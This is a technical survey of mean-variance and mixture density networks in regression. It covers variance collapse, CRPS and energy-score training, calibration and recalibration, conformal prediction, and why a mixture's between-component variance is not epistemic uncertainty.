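Regularization is the usual way to avoid fitting the training data too closely. It penalizes large weights, which keeps the learned functions smooth. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) studies its effect when one network predicts the mean and another predicts the precision, 1/σ². The outcome depends on how much weight the data get relative to the penalties and how the total penalty is split between the networks.

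When the penalties dominate, the predicted mean and variance are both nearly constant. With more weight on the data but a heavy penalty on the mean, the mean stays flat and the variance fits the pattern as if it were noise. Too light a penalty on the mean makes it pass through almost every training point, and too light a penalty on the precision makes the variance spiky and makes it follow individual errors. The mean follows the main pattern and the variance follows the noise only in a fairly narrow range between these failures. The changes from one behaviour to another were often abrupt, and they appeared in the same order on simulated data, four standard datasets and a climate simulation.

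Wong-Toi and colleagues also proved, for smooth functions in place of networks, that the loss has no lower limit if only one of the two functions is penalised, so both need a penalty. To avoid searching a full grid of settings, they searched along one diagonal, where the weight on the data rises as the mean's share of the penalty falls. They trained only the mean for the first half of training, which made the second half more stable. Jordahn and colleagues object that such tuning is often infeasible for very large models, and that heavily oversized networks can predict new cases well even after fitting every training point.

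### A mixture component that shrinks onto one point

The variance can also vanish in a mixture. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.1 and a mean equal to one observed value. If its standard deviation shrinks to one millionth, the density at that value is about 39,900 and the loss there is −10.6. Each further tenfold shrinkage lowers the loss by another 2.3, without limit. The other components still cover the remaining data, and losing a tenth of the weight raises the loss on those data by only about 0.1 per example. A single Gaussian has no other components to do this, so its variance can vanish only where the network fits a point exactly and treats it separately from its neighbours.

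A mixture component is more likely to collapse onto a single value when that value is repeated in the data. In the forest fires dataset, for example, many recorded values are zero, so a component can narrow around zero and lower the loss on all of them at once. The resulting low negative log-likelihood (NLL) reflects only how the data were rounded.

A variance floor, a minimum value for σ, removes the singularity. If y has unit variance and the floor on σ is 0.01, the density cannot exceed 39.9 and the loss cannot fall below −3.69. The precision of the measuring instrument is a sensible guide to the floor, since a model can't predict the outcome more precisely than it was recorded.

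Another remedy is to add a little random noise to y, drawn afresh each time the network trains on an example. A component much narrower than the noise would then miss the next draw. The noise also makes the prediction slightly wider. For the car at the obstacle, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises each component's variance from 0.01 to 0.0125.

### Components that collapse together or go unused

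For each example, every component has a responsibility: the share of the mixture's density at y that comes from that component. The mean's gradient for component k is

r_k (μ_k − y)/σ_k²

where r_k is the responsibility. A component with a responsibility near zero barely moves. If the data lie near −1 and +1 and a component starts at +5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its density at the nearest data is proportional to exp(−800), which a computer rounds to zero. It will stay unused. Starting with wide components whose means span the range of y avoids this.

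An optimiser can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change raises the loss. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, cite a proof that poor local minima in fitting Gaussian mixtures are combinations of two patterns: one component over several peaks, or several components on one peak. A badly chosen K also produces these patterns.

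The entropy of the mixture weights measures collapse. For two components, it is log 2, or 0.693, when the weights are equal and zero when one component has all the weight. When a mixture was fitted to two well-separated Gaussians with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the entropy was 0.687 at a learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) of 0.01, but only 0.010 at 0.1, which means one component held about 99.9% of the weight. For a network predicting two crossing sine waves, the average entropy over five runs was 0.416 with a standard deviation of 0.38, as expected if three runs worked perfectly and two collapsed completely. One training run is therefore weak evidence of whether a mixture network can fit a dataset.

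One remedy is to compute the responsibilities, hold them fixed, and multiply each component's mean gradient by its variance divided by its weight. This cancels the division by σ², so a component stretched over two peaks, which has a large variance, takes large steps and can escape. With a single component, the method is equivalent to β-NLL with β = 1, up to constants. On the two-Gaussian problem, it converged in about 500 steps, while the plain NLL took over 5,000. On the sine waves, the average entropy was 0.693 at every learning rate tried.

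The method had a better NLL on two of three standard datasets but overfitted the third, Boston house prices (−0.39 against −0.67). With ten components to model images of handwritten digits, it reached an entropy of 0.688, equivalent to about two equally weighted components, while training with the plain NLL reached 0.456.

### Training on CRPS or the energy score

Instead of the density at one point, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole cumulative distribution. It takes the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value, and integrates it over all values. For a Gaussian, the integral has a formula, which *Observation Assimilation Transformer* (2026) uses to train a weather model:

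CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The gradient of the CRPS with respect to the mean is 1 − 2Φ(z), which is always between −1 and 1. The two points from the earlier example, each one standard deviation from its predicted mean, both have gradients of size 0.68. An outlier six standard deviations away adds 18 to the NLL, but when σ = 1 its CRPS is 5.4.

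CRPS also can't fall below zero, so the loss no longer diverges when the predicted variance shrinks to zero around a training point. The variances are still fitted to training errors, though, so they can be too small on new data. A network that predicts every training target exactly, with zero variance, still gets the lowest possible score.

Since 2018, weather forecasters have trained networks this way to turn the output of several weather simulations into the parameters of a distribution (*Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, 2026). The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has become more popular partly because of the known pitfalls of the negative log-likelihood (NLL), according to *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026).

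*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) restates the standard proof that expected CRPS is lowest at the true distribution, so CRPS does not generally favour collapse to the mean. But it may favour the true distribution only mildly. At the obstacle, the correct two-path mixture has an expected CRPS of 0.53, compared with 0.60 for a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance and about 1.00 for a point prediction of 0. The mixture has an NLL of −0.19 and the Gaussian has 1.42, which means the mixture's typical density is five times as high. If the gap between two peaks matters for safety, CRPS alone gives a weak training signal for it.

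The energy score extends CRPS to several outputs by replacing absolute differences with distances. In *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) train on a weighted average of the energy score and the NLL. They derive an exact formula for the energy score of a mixture over one output, and the computation grows as K² for K components. When a component's standard deviation σ becomes very large and other components already cover the data point, the gradient for its mean falls as 1/σ³ under the NLL but only as 1/σ under the energy score, so wide components keep learning.

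They tested this on y = ±x³ with noise of standard deviation 3, where the minus sign occurs 30% of the time. Over 50 repetitions with 1,000 training points, the errors were as follows:

| Error in | Mixture network, NLL only | Mixture network, combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 10.767 | 1.128 |
| Overall standard deviation | 4.735 | 0.778 |
| Component weights | 0.382 | 0.095 |

The standard-deviation row should be read with caution because the paper gives the true variance as 9 + 0.138x⁶, while the set-up implies 9 + 0.84x⁶. Scored against the printed formula, a perfect forecast would have an error of about 13, close to the 12.4 to 12.9 reported for the methods built on a single Gaussian. If the scoring code also uses the printed formula, that row cannot rank the methods. The other two rows don't depend on the variance formula. The combined loss also beat the plain mixture network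 on test NLL on eight of ten standard datasets, often by a wide margin, so the improvement is not confined to the simulation.

Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, propose a loss for two-peaked targets that lets a network output one number per input instead of a mixture. The loss is the usual error plus the Wasserstein distance between a batch of predictions and the batch of true values, which measures how far one set of values must move to match the other. When predicting how badly an image classifier would err on datasets with two-peaked errors, the loss cut the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets (0 is a perfect match) by 45%, from 0.552 with squared error to 0.301. A mixture density network reached 0.320, so the new loss improved on it by only about 6%. On a dataset with three peaks, the mixture network did best on most measures.

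Matching the distribution across a batch does not give a distribution for any one input. At the obstacle, a network trained this way might predict a position on the left for half the photographs and on the right for the other half, but for a given photograph it would output a single position and no probability of a crash. It can't replace a density-regression network when the decision depends on that probability.

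### A training procedure and its warning signs

The following order combines these remedies.

1. Set aside held-out data for the variance and for choosing settings, and separate test data. Scale y to unit variance.
2. Train an ordinary network on squared error. Its error is the benchmark for the mean.
3. Set a floor on σ from the precision of the measurements. If y contains many repeated values, add noise at the scale of the rounding.
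4. For a single Gaussian, train the mean alone first, then both outputs with β-NLL at β = 0.5. For a mixture, start with wide, equally weighted components spread over the range of y, and run several random starts with the NLL or a combined loss.
5. Penalise the weights behind both the mean and the variance, and tune the balance on held-out data.
6. Track the ordinary NLL and the squared error separately. For a mixture, also track the component weights and the smallest σ.
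7. Refit or rescale the variance on held-out data before using the test data.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error stays well above the benchmark, with large predicted variances where the benchmark fits well | Badly fitted points have lost influence | Raise β, or train the mean alone for longer |
| On held-out data, squared errors average far more than the predicted variances | Variance fitted to training errors | Fit the variance on held-out data |
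| Mean nearly flat while the variance follows the pattern | Penalty on the mean too strong | Shift the penalty toward the variance |
| Variance spikes at individual training points | Penalty on the variance too weak | Shift the penalty toward the variance |
| Training NLL keeps falling while the smallest σ heads for zero or sits at its floor | A component has shrunk onto a point or a repeated value | Raise the floor or add noise to y |
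| One wide component spans two peaks, or one weight is near 1 | Components have collapsed | Lower the learning rate, restart, or add the energy score |
| A component's weight stays near zero from the start | Component began too far from the data, or K is too large | Restart with wider components, then try a smaller K |

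## Checking the predicted distribution and correcting it

A test set holds only one observed outcome for each input, so evaluators cannot compare the predicted distribution directly with the true one. If a car passes an obstacle on the left, for example, the data contains a position such as −1.04 but doesn't show that the car could also have passed on the right. Evaluators therefore have to pool many inputs. One approach is to score each forecast against its outcome and average the scores. Another is to check whether events that the model gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time.

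### Scores that favour the true distribution

A scoring rule turns a predicted distribution and an observed outcome into one number. If lower scores are better, the rule is proper when no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper when every other forecast has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the literature uses both sign conventions, so readers have to check whether a high published score is good or bad.

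An improper scoring rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast of 0.7 gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 1 gets 0.70. Under the NLL, which forecasters call the log score and where lower is better, the expected score is 0.61 for the honest forecast, 0.76 for a forecast of 0.9, and infinite for a forecast of 1.

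The log score (NLL) and the CRPS are both strictly proper. The CRPS is in the same units as y and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. If a Gaussian forecast has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome is 13, the formula from the previous section gives a CRPS of 1.99, and the NLL is 2.74. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 raises the CRPS to 2.44 and the NLL to 5.42, so the log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily.

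Part of any score comes from the randomness of the outcome. Let H be the predicted cumulative distribution and K the true one. At a single threshold u, the outcome falls below u with probability K(u), and the expected squared gap between H(u) and the observed 0 or 1 is (H(u) − K(u))² + K(u)(1 − K(u)). Adding this up over all thresholds, as the CRPS does, gives

expected CRPS = ∫ K(u)(1 − K(u)) du + ∫ (H(u) − K(u))² du

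Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, call the first integral the entropy and the second the divergence. The entropy depends only on the true distribution, and the divergence is zero only for a perfect forecast.

Suppose every driver passes the obstacle at exactly −1 or +1, with equal probability. K is then 0 below −1, one half between the paths, and 1 above +1. The integrand of the entropy is ¼ between the paths, a stretch of length 2, so the entropy is 0.5. A point prediction of 0 differs from K by one half everywhere between the paths, so its divergence is also 0.5 and its expected CRPS is 1. A point prediction of +1 has the same score, so the CRPS does not distinguish a point prediction that leads to a collision from one that is safe. With the original scatter of 0.1 around each path, the entropy is 0.528. The single Gaussian's expected CRPS is 0.604,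 so only 0.076 of it is due to the Gaussian's error.

Nobody knows the true entropy of real data, so a CRPS of 0.6 is hard to interpret without the score of another forecast on the same test cases, such as a forecast that ignores the input. The entropy of the model's own predicted distribution, however, can be computed for each input, and some abstention rules compare it with a threshold.

### Calibration, sharpness and a histogram to check them

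Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Both properties matter because a model that ignores x and always predicts the overall distribution of y is perfectly calibrated but almost useless.

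The usual check of calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), which works as follows.

1. For each test case, put the observed outcome into its own predicted cumulative distribution, u = F(y). In the example above, with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and an outcome of 13, u is Φ(1.5) = 0.93.
2. Repeat this for every case. Another input might have a predicted mean of 4, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an outcome of 3.8, which gives u = 0.34.
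3. Sort the values of u into ten equal bins from 0 to 1 and draw a histogram.

If the predictions are right, the histogram is flat apart from sampling noise. For example, u is at most 0.3 exactly when the outcome falls at or below the predicted 30% quantile, which should happen 30% of the time. With 1,000 test cases and ten equal bins, each bin should hold about 100 cases, give or take 10. The share of u values between 0.05 and 0.95 is the coverage of the central 90% intervals.

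The shape of an uneven histogram suggests the fault. These figures are for Gaussian data:

| Fault | Share in the lowest bin | Share in the two middle bins | Share in the highest bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Predicted standard deviation half the true one | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Predicted standard deviation twice the true one | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
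| Predicted mean too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 12% | 39% | Rising to the right |

A U-shaped histogram can come from errors in the predicted means as well as from predicted distributions that are too narrow. If the predicted mean is one standard deviation too low for half the inputs and one standard deviation too high for the other half, each outer bin holds 20% of the cases even though every predicted width is right. Widening those predictions would improve the histogram but leave the means wrong.

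### Calibrated on average, wrong in both groups

Suppose a model predicts a car's position error in metres, and half of the cases come from dry roads and half from icy roads. The true errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on dry roads and 3 on icy roads. A model that cannot detect ice gives every case the same forecast, an equal mixture of the two Gaussians. This forecast exactly matches the distribution of errors over all roads together, so its histogram is flat at any sample size.

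| | Dry roads | Icy roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors inside the model's 50% interval (±1.08 m) | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| Share of errors inside the model's 90% interval (±3.85 m) | 99.99% | 80% | 90% |

The intervals are too wide on dry roads and too narrow on icy ones, where one error in five falls outside the 90% interval. A strictly proper score penalizes this fault only slightly. The expected CRPS is 1.195 for this model and 1.128 for one that is given the road surface, a difference of about 6%.

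Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, criticised average calibration because it does not distinguish informative from uninformative uncertainty. They group test cases with similar predicted uncertainty and compare that uncertainty with the actual errors in each group. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) summarises this comparison by taking the gap between the root mean squared error and the root mean predicted variance in each group, dividing it by the latter, and averaging over the groups. According to *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, the ENCE of a nearly perfect model grows with the square root of the number of groups, so two ENCE values are comparable only if the grouping is the same.

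Grouping by predicted uncertainty would still miss the fault on icy roads, because the model predicts the same uncertainty for every case and that uncertainty is right on average. Someone has to know that road surface matters and split the test data by it, because no general-purpose metric can replace that knowledge.

The result of a calibration check also depends on the metric. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) tested calibration metrics for regression separately from any model and found that they often disagree. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) maps how the many definitions of calibration relate and shows that some are logically independent, so a model can satisfy one and not another.

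### Rescaling and recalibrating

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted variance by one factor, s², fitted on held-out data. For Gaussian predictions, the factor that minimises the held-out NLL is the average of (y − μ)²/σ². If the predicted standard deviations are half what they should be, this average is about 4 and the correction doubles them. Levi and colleagues found that such scaling performed as well as far more complex methods. Scaling cannot correct a biased mean, a wrong shape or a wrong ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

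Mixtures need more care, because stretching the whole distribution around its mean by a factor of 2 would move the paths around the obstacle from ±1 to ±2, where nobody drives. Scaling only the component variances leaves the paths at ±1.

A more flexible method corrects the probabilities instead of the widths. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) computes u = F(y), the predicted cumulative probability of the outcome y, for each held-out case and lets R(p) be the share of cases with u at most p. It smooths R with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing function, and replaces each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)). If only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fell below the predicted 95% quantile, that value now receives a cumulative probability of about 80%. The corrected density is p(y) R′(F(y)), where R′ is the slope of R, so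 it preserves a gap between two peaks.

The calibration error is the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies at chosen probability levels. For a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights, recalibration reduced this error on all eight datasets, for example from 0.183 to 0.024 on stock prices. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six datasets and rose slightly on two.

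The method applies the same R to every input. The pooled histogram for dry and icy roads is already flat, so R(p) = p and the forecasts for both stay the same. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) lets the correction depend on the forecast, which can help when the model gives different forecasts to different groups.

In October 2026, Wessel and Allen, in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026), looked at errors in particular ranges of y. They divide the range into regions, apply the method of Kuleshov and colleagues inside each one, and then rescale the regions so that their predicted probabilities match how often outcomes fall in them. They tested it on a network that predicts the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany, with special attention to negative prices,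 which are rare but costly and occurred in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. These are the results for 2019 and 2020:

| Correction | Calibration error, all hours | Calibration error, negative prices | CRPS (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| One R for all forecasts | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| R depends on the forecast | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 2.78 |
| Separate R for each region of y | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

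The uncorrected network looked excellent over all hours, but the negative prices it predicted were too far below zero. The single R barely changed this because few hours had negative prices, and the forecast-dependent version made it worse. Only the regional correction fixed the problem. Every correction slightly raised the CRPS, so a user who tracks only the average score would have rejected the regional correction, even though it fixed the rare and costly cases.

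### Conformal prediction

Recalibration is only approximate when held-out data are limited. Conformal prediction returns a region rather than a full distribution, but it guarantees the region's coverage at any sample size. Split conformal prediction, the usual version, sets the region's size from errors on data kept out of training.

Suppose a Gaussian network has nine held-out cases, and the target is an 80% interval. For each case, compute the score |y − μ|/σ. In order, the nine scores are

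0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.6

With n held-out cases and a target of 1 − α, the rule selects the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 1.9. For a new input with μ = 10 and σ = 2, the interval is 10 ± 1.9 × 2, or 6.2 to 13.8. The Gaussian's own 80% interval would be 10 ± 2.6, so the network was overconfident on the held-out cases.

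The rule works if the nine cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, so it lands among the lowest eight with probability 80%. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The 80% holds even if the network is badly wrong, though its intervals will then be wide. A 95% interval would need position 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine cases, so the method returns the whole range of y.

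An interval around the mean is a poor choice for the obstacle, because an interval from −1.08 to +1.08 covers 80% of drivers and includes the crash zone. A highest-density region instead collects the values of y with the highest predicted density, and can consist of separate pieces. *HPD-split*, a 2022 method, scores each held-out case by the predicted probability of all values that are denser than the observed one. At the obstacle, an outcome at the centre of a path scores 0, and an outcome 0.1 from the nearer centre scores 0.68. Suppose the nine held-out scores are

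0.05, 0.18, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.66, 0.79, 0.90, 0.97

The eighth score is 0.90, so the region contains every y that scores at most 0.90. For the two-path mixture, the region runs from −1.16 to −0.84 and from +0.84 to +1.16. Its total length is 0.66 instead of 2.16, and the obstacle lies outside it. It took the network's 90% region to cover 80% of the held-out outcomes, which is again a sign of overconfidence.

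Using the density itself as the score would be simpler but worse. Ohn (2026) points out in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets* that a single density threshold for all inputs gives different interval coverage at different inputs, even when the density estimate is perfect. This is because a narrow distribution has more of its probability above the threshold than a wide one.

### What the guarantee covers

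For exchangeable data, interval coverage is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. Both bounds apply to coverage averaged over new inputs and possible held-out sets. The true coverage of an 80% interval varies from one held-out set to another, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for nine held-out cases and about 1.3 points for 1,000. The guarantee does not hold when the new data come from a different source.

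No method can guarantee exactly 90% interval coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. On the dry and icy roads, a conformal 90% interval built from absolute errors would again be about ±3.85 m, which covers 90% of errors on average but misses 20% of those on ice. If the designer knows the groups, calibrating on a separate held-out set for each gives 90% coverage in both, with intervals of ±1.64 m on dry roads and ±4.93 m on icy ones.

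In a November 2026 paper, Ohn studies how close a method can come for single inputs if the true density varies smoothly. Ohn separates a region's excess size into a part from covering too much probability and a part from including the wrong values of y. HPD-split uses one threshold for all inputs, so it removes the density estimate's error only on average. Ohn proves that its interval coverage at single inputs can therefore be as inaccurate as the density estimate, and proposes two-stage calibration, which uses three sets of data.

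1. Fit a density on the first set. For a new input x, this density fixes a series of candidate regions, from small to large.
2. In the second set, find the cases whose inputs lie near x, and count how many of their outcomes fall inside each candidate region. This estimates the true interval coverage of each region at x.
3. Use the third set to choose the threshold by the conformal rule, so the average guarantee still holds.

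The estimate in the second step doesn't depend on the quality of the density. For a density with standard smoothness (β = 2), three input variables and five output variables, the error in interval coverage at a single input shrinks with the amount of data n roughly like n^(−2/7) under two-stage calibration and n^(−1/6) under HPD-split. Halving the error takes about 11 times the data with two-stage calibration and 64 times with HPD-split. But the rate for two-stage calibration is n^(−2/(4 + number of input variables)), so with 100 input variables, halving the error would take more than 10^15 times the data. For a camera image, a designer would have to find neighbours using a few summary features. Interval coverage would then be right for each value of those features, not for each image.

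Calibration cannot correct the shape of a prediction region. In one of Ohn's illustrations, the true distribution has two peaks, but the fitted density is a single Gaussian. A 90% region based on the Gaussian's probabilities covers 98% of outcomes. Two-stage calibration brings coverage close to 90%, but the region is still one interval that includes the empty gap between the peaks. If the peaks were a car's possible paths to the left and right of an obstacle, the calibrated region would have about the right coverage but still include the obstacle. The choice of output family therefore still matters after calibration.

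Ohn tested the methods on three simulated problems with three inputs and two or five outputs, using 5,000 examples and a 90% target. Average interval coverage was close to 90% for every method. Two-stage calibration had about the same error at individual inputs whichever density estimate it used. HPD-split's error was small when the network fitted well and large on the two harder problems with five outputs. Two-stage calibration did worse than HPD-split when the density estimate was already accurate. It needs more data for calibration, which left 3,000 examples for fitting the density instead of 4,000.

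### Why one training run is not enough

These checks all apply to one trained network. Training the same method again with different random starting weights or a different sample of training data can give quite different scores. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each of several methods 50 times at each training size on six regression datasets, drawing a new training sample every time.

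On Seoul bike rentals, with 100 training examples, the CRPS of a single run of a Gaussian network typically differed from the 50-run average by 93.6% of that average, and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of it. Averaging the predictions of five such networks in an ensemble barely reduced the typical difference, to 91.4%. For dropout, which switches off random parts of one network at prediction time and averages the results, the typical difference on this dataset was at most 16.7% across the training sizes tested.

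The Gaussian network did not improve steadily with more data. Its CRPS on the bike data was 0.84 at 10 examples (standard deviation 0.13), 0.95 at 100 (0.48), and 0.49 at 500 (0.02). Training with β-NLL instead of plain NLL removed such spikes on all three datasets where Zhan and colleagues tried it. More restarts and longer training, tried on one of these datasets, helped only partly. This suggests that the loss contributes to the instability, as the gradient analysis of Seitzer and colleagues would predict.

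The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset and the amount of training data. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, estimated the probability that dropout truly has a lower average CRPS than an ensemble. On a building energy-efficiency dataset, this probability was 1.00 with 50 training examples and 0.02 with 200. On concrete strength it was 0.45 with 200 examples, so the data did not favour either method. On yacht data the ensemble did better at every training set size.

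A real difference can disappear in a repeat experiment. On the group's synthetic data with 50 training examples, dropout was better by 0.015 on average, but it would be ahead in only 72% of new pairs of runs. Both papers used small networks and at most 2,000 training examples, and at 2,000 there was almost no spread between runs. The warning therefore applies most strongly when data is scarce, which is also where Guilhoto and colleagues recommend mixture networks. The CRPS varied less between runs than the NLL did, so it is worth reporting even if the network was trained on the NLL.

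### What to report

1. Give the average NLL and CRPS on test data, state that lower is better, and add the scores of a forecast that ignores the input.
2. Show the PIT histogram with the number of test cases. Add the interval coverage and average width of the intervals at several levels, such as 50%, 90% and 99%.
3. Repeat these checks for groups of inputs that matter, such as icy roads, and for the outcomes that matter, such as negative prices or collisions.
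4. Name the exact calibration metric, with its formula and number of bins.
5. Say which data fitted the correction and how many cases there were, and show results before and after.
6. For a conformal region, give the target, the score, the number of held-out cases, the average size of the region and its interval coverage by group. Explain why the data should be exchangeable.
7. For predictions with several peaks, give the probability assigned to the gap between them, which average scores barely register.
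8. Repeat the training with different random starts and, if data are scarce, different training samples. Give the mean and standard deviation of each score and the number of runs that failed.
9. State which validation metric chose the saved version of the network. Lafage and colleagues show that a network can reach its best value on different metrics at different points in training.

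## Splitting the spread inside a single mixture network

A calibrated predictive distribution has about the right width, but calibration does not show how much of that width comes from noise and how much from gaps in the training data. People usually separate the two by running several models and measuring how much they disagree. A moving car has little time for that, so in a 2018 robotics conference paper, Choi and colleagues tried to estimate both quantities from one pass through a single mixture density network. Researchers still use the paper's formula and its labels for the two quantities.

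### The variance of one mixture

Let m = Σ α_k μ_k be the mean of the mixture at an input x, where component k has weight α_k, mean μ_k and variance σ_k². For a draw from component k, the distance from m breaks into two steps:

y − m = (y − μ_k) + (μ_k − m)

Squaring this gives (y − μ_k)², which averages to σ_k², and (μ_k − m)², which is a constant. It also gives a cross term, 2(y − μ_k)(μ_k − m), which averages to zero because draws from component k are centred on μ_k. Averaging over the components then gives

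Var[y | x] = Σ α_k σ_k² + Σ α_k (μ_k − m)²

The sum containing σ_k² is the within-component variance, and the sum containing the squared distances between means is the between-component variance. This identity is the law of total variance. In the obstacle example, the two variances are 0.01 and 1.00, which add up to 1.01. For the earlier mixture with weights of 0.69 and 0.31, they are 0.02 and 0.86.

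Choi and colleagues interpret the within-component variance as aleatoric, because researchers commonly interpret the variance output of an ordinary Gaussian network as noise in the data. They interpret the between-component variance as epistemic, a measure of "our ignorance about the model". Computing both variances requires only outputs that the network has already produced.

That makes the method fast. It took 48.08 milliseconds, while a 2017 method by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal took 1,209.12 milliseconds, about 25 times as long. The 2017 method is slower because it runs a network 50 times with dropout. A controller that updates ten times a second, like the one in the driving experiment, has 100 milliseconds for each step.

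### Three synthetic tests

Choi and colleagues built three artificial problems to check the labels. The inputs were points on a square with both coordinates between −6 and 6, and the target was a rippled surface with a height of 5 at the centre. The mixture networks had ten components and two hidden layers of 256 units.

The heavy-noise test added random errors between −2 and +2 to the targets in one quarter of the square. The missing-data test removed every training point from that quarter. The last test drew data from both the surface and its upside-down copy, so almost every input had two correct answers. This was meant to resemble the situation of a driver who can pass a car on either side.

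The two middle columns below give their results. The right-hand column is an addition that applies the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

| Test | Within-component variance | Between-component variance | Would more data shrink the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | High | High or low | No |
| Missing data | High | High | Yes, if it came from the empty quarter |
| Two functions at once | Low | High | No |

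The missing-data test is the best evidence for the method. The between-component variance rose more clearly in the empty quarter than the within-component variance did, while both of Kendall and Gal's measures barely changed there. The heavy-noise test gave less clear evidence, because the between-component variance was high in some parts of the noisy quarter and low in others. Where it was high, the two variances would look the same to a user as they do for missing data.

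Where the surface has height f, the two functions give the correct answers +f and −f, and a network that has learned them has a between-component variance of f². This variance is 25 at the centre of the square and zero on the ring where the surface crosses zero. Choi and colleagues saw this pattern, with high values wherever the two functions were far apart, and attributed it to the data being harder to fit there. But they also reported that the mixture network modelled both functions accurately, and there was no shortage of data anywhere on the square. The supposed measure of ignorance was therefore high for a network that had learned the right answer.

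The paper's definitions make a driver's choice between two open sides aleatoric, but the formula counts 1.00 of the total variance of 1.01 as epistemic.

### Why two valid answers are not ignorance

The algebra is correct, but the law of total variance holds for any way of sorting outcomes into groups, so justifying the labels requires a separate argument about what the groups mean.

Choi and colleagues base their interpretation on another identity, which splits expected squared error into the noise variance and the squared distance between the prediction and the true function. That distance is a reasonable definition of epistemic uncertainty. They then match the two identities term by term, so that the within-component variance corresponds to the noise and the between-component variance to the distance from the true function.

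This step fails because the between-component variance measures only how much the network's component means differ from each other. If all ten component means equal 3 at an input where the true value is 7, the between-component variance is zero even though the squared error is 16.

For the between-component variance to measure ignorance, the components would have to be rival guesses, and the weights would have to express how plausible each guess is. The members of an ensemble roughly fit that description, because each is a complete attempt at the answer and more data should bring them together. The components of one mixture are parts of a single answer. Bishop interpreted the weight α_k as the probability that the target came from component k, and his training gradient pushes the weights toward frequencies in the data. The gradient of the NLL with respect to the raw score of component k is

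α_k − r_k

where r_k is the component's responsibility for the observed value.

Suppose the network gives the left-hand path a weight of 0.8, but drivers split evenly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the left-hand score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for each driver who goes left and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for each driver who goes right. The average is +0.3, so the optimiser lowers the score. The average reaches zero only when the weight is 0.5, which makes the between-component variance 1.

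More recordings from the same sensors will not reduce the between-component variance from there, though a new input, such as the driver's intended exit, could. Small samples tend to understate it. If the network sets each weight to the share of training drivers who took that path, the variance after n drivers averages 1 − 1/n, which is 0 after one driver, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. It therefore rises as data accumulate, whereas epistemic uncertainty should fall.

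*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) formalizes this distinction by treating a prediction as two random draws. The first selects a network from a set of competing ones, and the second produces an outcome from that network. Uncertainty about which network to use is epistemic, and the randomness of the outcome given the network is aleatoric. In an ensemble of mixture networks, the component is chosen after the network, so several peaks within one network's prediction reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

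Guilhoto and colleagues also prove that their epistemic term shrinks to zero as data grow, if the networks can represent the true distribution and training finds it. No such theorem can hold for the between-component variance, because at the obstacle it would still be 1 even for a perfect network trained on unlimited data.

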